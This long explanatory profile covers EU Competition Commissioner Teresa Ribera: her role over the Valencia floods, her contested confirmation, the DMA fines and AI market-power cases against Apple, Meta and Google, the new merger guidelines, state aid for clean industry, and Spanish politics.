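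Her account of who does what was broadly correct. The state weather agency, which came under her ministry, issued its highest warning at about 07:30. The regional government sent its alert to mobile phones at 20:11, after water had swept through several towns. But the ministry's river authority, the Confederación Hidrográfica del Júcar, sent the regional emergency centre no specific notice about the Poyo ravine between 16:13 and 18:43, although its sensors recorded a violent rise in the water there that afternoon. The regional government made this gap central to its defence. Raúl de la Hoz, a PP member, told Ribera at the hearing that the authority itself said it had sent no alert because that was not its job.

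The courts have so far focused on the regional government. In March 2025 the investigating judge in Catarroja named two former regional officials as suspects: Salomé Pradas, who had been in charge of emergencies, and her deputy, Emilio Argüeso. The judge considered the property damage unavoidable but the deaths avoidable, and found that the public alert had come too late and had given the wrong instructions. She declined to extend the investigation to the weather agency and the river authority, and the provincial court upheld her decision. Carlos Mazón, the regional president, had spent much of the afternoon of the floods at lunch in a restaurant. When he announced his resignation in November 2025, no court had named Ribera as a suspect.

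The evidence on the warnings favours her, but her record on the flood works is harder to defend. The national government was responsible for the works, and twenty years after the announcement it had still not built the dam at Cheste. The PP held power for almost six and a half of those years and the Socialists for the rest, including six with Ribera as the minister responsible. It is uncertain how much the dam would have reduced a flood of that size, and local and regional planners had also let towns expand onto flood-prone land.

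### The bargain and the vote

At the hearing, five EPP members asked Ribera to promise to resign if she was implicated in wrongdoing. Three were referring to the floods and two to a fuel fraud case that she said she had nothing to do with. She made no such promise, and the EPP delayed her approval.

Parliament votes on the Commission as a whole, so every group needs the others' candidates to get through. The Socialists and liberals had their own objections to Raffaele Fitto, an Italian from Giorgia Meloni's hard-right party, and to Olivér Várhelyi, nominated by Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary. The committees postponed their verdicts on all of them. Feijóo, the PP leader, called on Spain to replace Ribera, and the agriculture minister, Luis Planas, was mentioned as an alternative, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and far-right rebellion against Commissioner-designate Teresa Ribera* (2024).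 Von der Leyen reportedly stood by Ribera.

On 20 November Ribera defended her ministry's handling of the floods before the Spanish Congress. That evening, after the EPP, Socialists and liberals reached a deal, the committees approved her, Fitto and the other vice-presidents, as well as Várhelyi. Várhelyi lost part of his portfolio. Fitto kept his vice-presidency, but the Socialists' and liberals' disapproval was noted in his letter of confirmation.

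Ribera was approved without conditions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament committees endorse tripartite political agreement* reported that the EPP and the far-right Patriots for Europe tried and failed to add a duty to resign to the letter approving her. Their demands appear only in annexes to the letter, which the European Parliament (2024) published. The EPP's demand was stricter, requiring her to go if any charges or proceedings over the floods could harm the Commission's reputation. The Patriots asked for her resignation only if she was convicted or found guilty of serious misconduct. In the main letter, committee coordinators representing at least two-thirds of the members judged her qualified for the post.

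The Greens complained that the EPP had used procedure to humiliate Ribera. They also disliked the Socialists' concessions to save her appointment, because the deal gave Meloni's party a vice-presidency and opened the way for it to join the majority.

Parliament approved the Commission on 27 November 2024 by 370 votes to 282, with 36 abstentions. That was 54% of the votes cast, the narrowest approval any Commission had received, and 31 fewer votes than von der Leyen had won in her own election in July. The PP's members voted against a Commission led by their own group's candidate because of Ribera, while Meloni's party voted in favour. Ribera took office four days later.

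## Competition chief since December 2024: Big Tech, AI and mergers

Ribera inherited several large investigations from Vestager. She had to finish them while Donald Trump, back in the White House from January 2025, threatened tariffs on countries that regulated American technology companies.

### The fines on Apple, Meta and Google

On 23 April 2025, the Commission imposed its first fines under the DMA, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta. Ribera shared responsibility for both decisions with Virkkunen. Apple had prevented app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. Meta had made Facebook and Instagram users choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their personal data for advertising. Under the DMA, users who refuse to have their data combined must still get an equivalent service that uses less of it.

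Both companies challenged their fines in the EU's General Court. Meta had already introduced less personalised advertisements in November 2024, and in December 2025 it agreed to give users a clearer option to choose them, starting in January 2026.

On 5 September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology. This was an ordinary antitrust case, so it belonged to Ribera's portfolio alone, although the commissioners adopt such decisions together. When a web page loads, an automatic auction decides which advertisements appear on it. Google runs the main tool that publishers use to sell advertising space, tools that advertisers use to buy it, and an exchange, AdX, that connects the two. The Commission found that since 2014 Google had used both sets of tools to favour AdX, for example by giving AdX the value of the best rival bid before AdX placed its own.

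The Commission gave Google 60 days to propose a way to end this conflict of interest. Ribera suggested that Google might have to sell part of the business. Google said it would appeal, and in November it offered changes that did not include a sale.

Google's next fine, €890 million on 23 July 2026, was again under the DMA. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reported that €430 million was for stopping developers from pointing Google Play users to cheaper offers elsewhere and €460 million was for favouring Google's own services in search results. The search decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers services such as price comparison, flights, trains and hotels. Google had 60 days to stop both practices or risk daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Straits Times' *Google hit with $1.3 billion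 EU fine* (2026) reported that Google seemed likely to avoid further fines, since regulators praised its progress.

The White House called the Apple and Meta fines "economic extortion". Meta compared the changes the Commission demanded to a multibillion-dollar tariff, and Apple said the Commission was making its products less private and secure. After the advertising decision, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to new tariffs. Every company fined under the DMA so far is American, but this is weak evidence of discrimination because the law applies above fixed thresholds for size and number of users, which few European platforms meet. TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, is also a gatekeeper.

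Ribera's answer has been consistent. In August 2025 she told the Financial Times that the EU should be prepared to abandon its trade deal with the United States if Trump carried out his threats against its digital rules. When she announced the July 2026 fine, she spoke of a "duty to defend rule of law", according to The Irish Times' *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump’s threats* (2026).

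Other critics thought the Commission too timid. Apple's fine was about 0.14% of its yearly turnover and Google's 2026 fine about 0.25%, while the DMA allows up to 10%. The Commission could reply that the law was new and had bound the companies only since March 2024. Damages can also add to the cost of fines. Price-comparison firms have already won hundreds of millions from Google in national courts, and the 2026 decision could help them and others claim more, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026).

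The complaint about delay is harder to answer. The DMA was supposed to be faster than antitrust law, and the Commission aims to finish an investigation of this kind within 12 months. It took 13 months to finish the Apple and Meta cases but almost 28 to finish the Google case, although it opened all three on the same day. The advertising case took more than four years, including at least a few days of delay for political reasons. The Commission reportedly held back the announcement because the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, feared it would jeopardise a promised cut in American tariffs on European cars. Ribera got the fine through but did not control its timing.

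### AI and market power

Ribera has approached AI mainly as a question of market power. A company that wants to offer an AI assistant needs data, computing power (often rented from a cloud provider) and a way to reach people, such as a phone, a search engine or a messaging app. A few large companies control many of these and sell AI products of their own, so they have the means and a motive to keep rivals out. She worries most that they could do so before an ordinary investigation ends.

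In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses so that other companies could no longer use it to offer general AI assistants, while Meta's own assistant stayed. The Commission opened an antitrust investigation that December. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee, which Ribera said was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors".

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while the investigation continued. Such "interim measures" require evidence of a probable breach and of serious harm that a later decision could not repair. The Commission rarely uses them, and its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in almost two decades. Ribera justified the Meta order by citing the speed of AI markets and the risk that companies would be forced out (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI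 chatbots*). The order can last until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue for ignoring it.

Meta said it would appeal. It argued that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. It also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that their assistants strained its systems. The Commission rejected these last two arguments in its full decision, published in October 2026 and summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

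Meta has a point about OpenAI, whose ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users through its own app and website. The case for the order is stronger for small companies such as Luzia, a Madrid start-up that launched its assistant on WhatsApp and could not easily take its users elsewhere. The order also only restores terms Meta had offered before it had a competing product to protect. In late 2026 the order was in force and the investigation was still open.

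The second case concerns Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above the ordinary links in search results. The Commission opened it in December 2025 to find out whether Google was using publishers' work without paying them fairly or giving them a real chance to refuse. Publishers complain that people who read the summary no longer click through to the article it draws on. The case also covers Google's use of YouTube videos for AI.

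In June 2026 Google announced that publishers could opt out of its AI search features without losing their ordinary search ranking. The Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about the opt-out in July, and their answers could decide whether Google is fined, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). But a publisher who opts out disappears from the part of the page that people increasingly see first, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*. A publisher acting alone would probably lose readers to competitors who stayed in. Five French publishers' groups submitted further evidence in October, after AI Overviews launched in France, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*. The investigation was still open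 then.

The Commission has also used the DMA to open up Google's products without accusing the company of a breach. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share search data with competitors from January 2027 and to open Android to rival AI services. Users should start to benefit from the Android changes in July 2027, according to Euronews' *EU orders Google to open Android to rival AI services* (2026). Google has warned that sharing search data could endanger people's privacy.

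Ribera and Virkkunen moved more cautiously on cloud services. In November 2025 the Commission opened two inquiries into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, the two largest providers, should be gatekeepers even though they do not meet the DMA's usual thresholds. Those thresholds count users in a way that suits a social network better than a service sold to companies. The Commission aimed to finish both inquiries in about a year. It planned to spend about 18 months on a third, into whether the DMA's rules fit cloud computing at all, for example when customers find it difficult to move their data to another provider. The three inquiries do not involve any accusation that Amazon or Microsoft broke the law.

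At a conference in Madrid on 14 September 2026, Ribera described AI companies' warnings that the technology could get out of control as "absolutely worrying" (Vélez, 2026). She also thought a debate on regulating data centres was a good idea, arguing that regulation could help to identify quickly where problems with AI might arise (laSexta, 2026).

She spoke mostly about economic power that day. She said it was hard to find another time in history when it had been as concentrated as it was among the digital giants, and she wanted ways to prevent this. She called for international agreement on "transparent and safe" regulation that keeps markets competitive and makes those who develop and run AI accountable. She added that society should benefit, partly because public money had helped pay for the technology.

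Asked whether the EU should change its technology rules to avoid conflict with the United States, Ribera said Europe should keep them. She favoured dialogue but said this did not mean "giving in because it suits someone else better", according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026). She did not say how dangerous advanced AI might be or which technical safeguards it needs.

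### The new merger guidelines

On 7 December 2026 Ribera presented the merger guidelines that von der Leyen had asked for in her mission letter. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from 1 January 2027. The underlying law has not changed. The Commission must still block a merger that would significantly impede effective competition. The guidelines explain how it will apply that test:

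- Innovation and investment get more weight, including benefits that take years to appear.
- Sustainability and resilience, meaning the ability to withstand shocks such as a lost supplier, can count as part of competition.
- An "innovation shield" gives more legal certainty to harmless deals involving research projects and innovative start-ups.
- The Commission explains for the first time how it will assess possible killer acquisitions.

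EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) says the guidelines also cover when national governments may intervene in a merger that raises no competition problem. Such intervention had caused a dispute in 2025, when the Commission objected to conditions Italy had placed on the bank UniCredit's bid for a smaller rival. In September 2026 Ribera promised to clarify how environmental resilience could help a deal win approval, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*.

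The argument for larger companies is that a mobile network or a new train costs much the same to develop however many customers pay for it, so a bigger company can spread the cost more widely and may invest more. Von der Leyen said the guidelines would help European companies reach the size they need to become "global champions". France and Germany had wanted something similar since 2019, when the Commission blocked a merger between the train makers Siemens and Alstom.

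But merger control may not have kept European companies small. Over the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99% of the mergers it reviewed, and 95% without conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). These figures leave out deals that companies never proposed because they expected a refusal, so they understate the effect of the old rules. Even so, they lend some support to Ribera's 2024 statement to Parliament that the larger obstacle was a single market still divided along national lines.

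The main fear is higher prices. The 2004 guidelines measured concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. Four mobile operators with 25% each give 4 × 25², or 2,500. If two of them merge, the total becomes 50² + 25² + 25², or 3,750, an increase of 1,250. Under those guidelines, an increase of less than 150 was unlikely to cause concern in a market this concentrated.

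Such a merger may still bring benefits, and economists have studied the trade-off most closely in telecoms. Christos Genakos, Tommaso Valletti and Frank Verboven compared mobile markets in 33 countries between 2002 and 2014. They estimated that going from four operators to three raised customers' bills by about 16% on average and investment per operator by about 19%. Total investment in the industry did not clearly change, because there was one fewer operator. If that pattern still holds, customers pay more without a clear rise in total investment, although the total does not show whether the money was better spent.

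Ribera said the reform was no "blank cheque" and that mergers would remain under strict control, according to RTVE's *Bruselas flexibiliza las reglas sobre fusiones para crear grandes empresas* (2026). She said the effect on prices was still fundamental, but that competition was also about "tomorrow's products". Companies would have to show, not just promise, that the benefits were verifiable and would reach consumers in Europe, according to Europa Press' *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026).

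That condition is sensible but will be hard to apply. The Commission can estimate next year's prices from existing sales, but it has much less evidence for judging a company's promise of a better network in eight years. If the promise is broken, separating the merged companies is slow and expensive. The strictness of the reform will therefore depend on how much proof Ribera's officials demand in the first big cases, which may well be in telecoms.

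The guidelines also address killer acquisitions only in part. They set out how the Commission will judge such deals, but they cannot change the turnover thresholds in the Merger Regulation, so the Commission still depends on national authorities to refer smaller deals. Italy, for example, referred the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software manages computing for AI. The Commission cleared that deal without conditions in December 2024, three weeks after Ribera took office.

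### Clean industry and the 2035 car rule

Ribera's main achievement across both climate and competition policy is the State aid framework for clean industry, which the Commission adopted in June 2025. Until the end of 2030, it lets governments get faster approval for aid to renewables, factories that cut their emissions and clean technology manufacturers.

Governments can also subsidise electricity for industries that use a lot of it. The discount can be up to half the wholesale price, on up to half of a company's consumption, but it cannot take the price below €50 per MWh. If power costs €90 per MWh, the floor limits the discount to €40, an average of €20 per MWh across all the company's electricity use. The company must spend at least half of the aid on investments that help decarbonise the power system. The framework limits what each company can receive but not a government's total spending,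 so it does little about the "subsidy races" Ribera had warned of.

Fears that Ribera would obstruct nuclear power now have less basis. In December 2025, after an investigation of about a year, the Commission approved Poland's support for its first nuclear plant, including about €14 billion of public capital.

She had less success with cars. A 2023 EU law required new cars and vans to emit no carbon dioxide from 2035, which in practice would end sales of new petrol and diesel models. Carmakers and several governments, led by Germany and Italy, wanted it relaxed because electric cars were selling more slowly than expected and Chinese competitors were gaining market share. Ribera defended the deadline, arguing that changing it would punish companies that had already invested and leave Europe further behind.

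On 16 December 2025 the Commission nevertheless proposed a 90% cut instead of 100%. Manufacturers would have to compensate for the remaining 10% with low-carbon European steel or cleaner fuels, but could keep selling some plug-in hybrids and combustion cars. The proposal thus gave up the clear end date that Ribera had wanted to protect. It needed the agreement of national governments and the European Parliament to become law.

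### Gaza and the change of government in Spain

Her sharpest public break with the Commission was over Gaza, which was outside her portfolio. In a speech at Sciences Po in Paris on 4 September 2025, she said that "the genocide in Gaza" exposed Europe's failure to act and speak with one voice. No other senior member of the Commission had used the word so openly. A spokeswoman replied that it was for courts to decide whether genocide had taken place and that the commissioners had not adopted a position. Israel's foreign ministry accused Ribera of repeating Hamas propaganda. Her language was close to that of Sánchez's government, which had become one of Israel's strongest critics in the EU. Six days later von der Leyen proposed suspending part of the EU's trade concessions to Israel, without using the word "genocide".

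The defeat of Sánchez's PSOE on 29 November 2026 raised the possibility that Ribera would return to Madrid, since the party would need a new leader. In an interview published a week later, El Español's *Teresa Ribera, vicepresidenta de la UE* (2026), she said "my place is in Europe" and did not share her opinion on the succession. She hoped the new government would base its programme on European values and said opposing the green agenda would be a return to the past. She also said she could talk to ministers from Vox if the party joined the government.

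That government will not be able to dismiss her. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments, and a change of government at home does not shorten their five-year term. Ribera would have to leave if von der Leyen asked her to resign or if Parliament voted out the whole Commission, which takes two-thirds of the votes cast. The Court of Justice can also remove a commissioner for serious misconduct, but only if national governments acting together, or the Commission, request it. Otherwise her term runs until late 2029, though she will spend the rest of it without an ally in Madrid to argue her side when ministers meet in Brussels.
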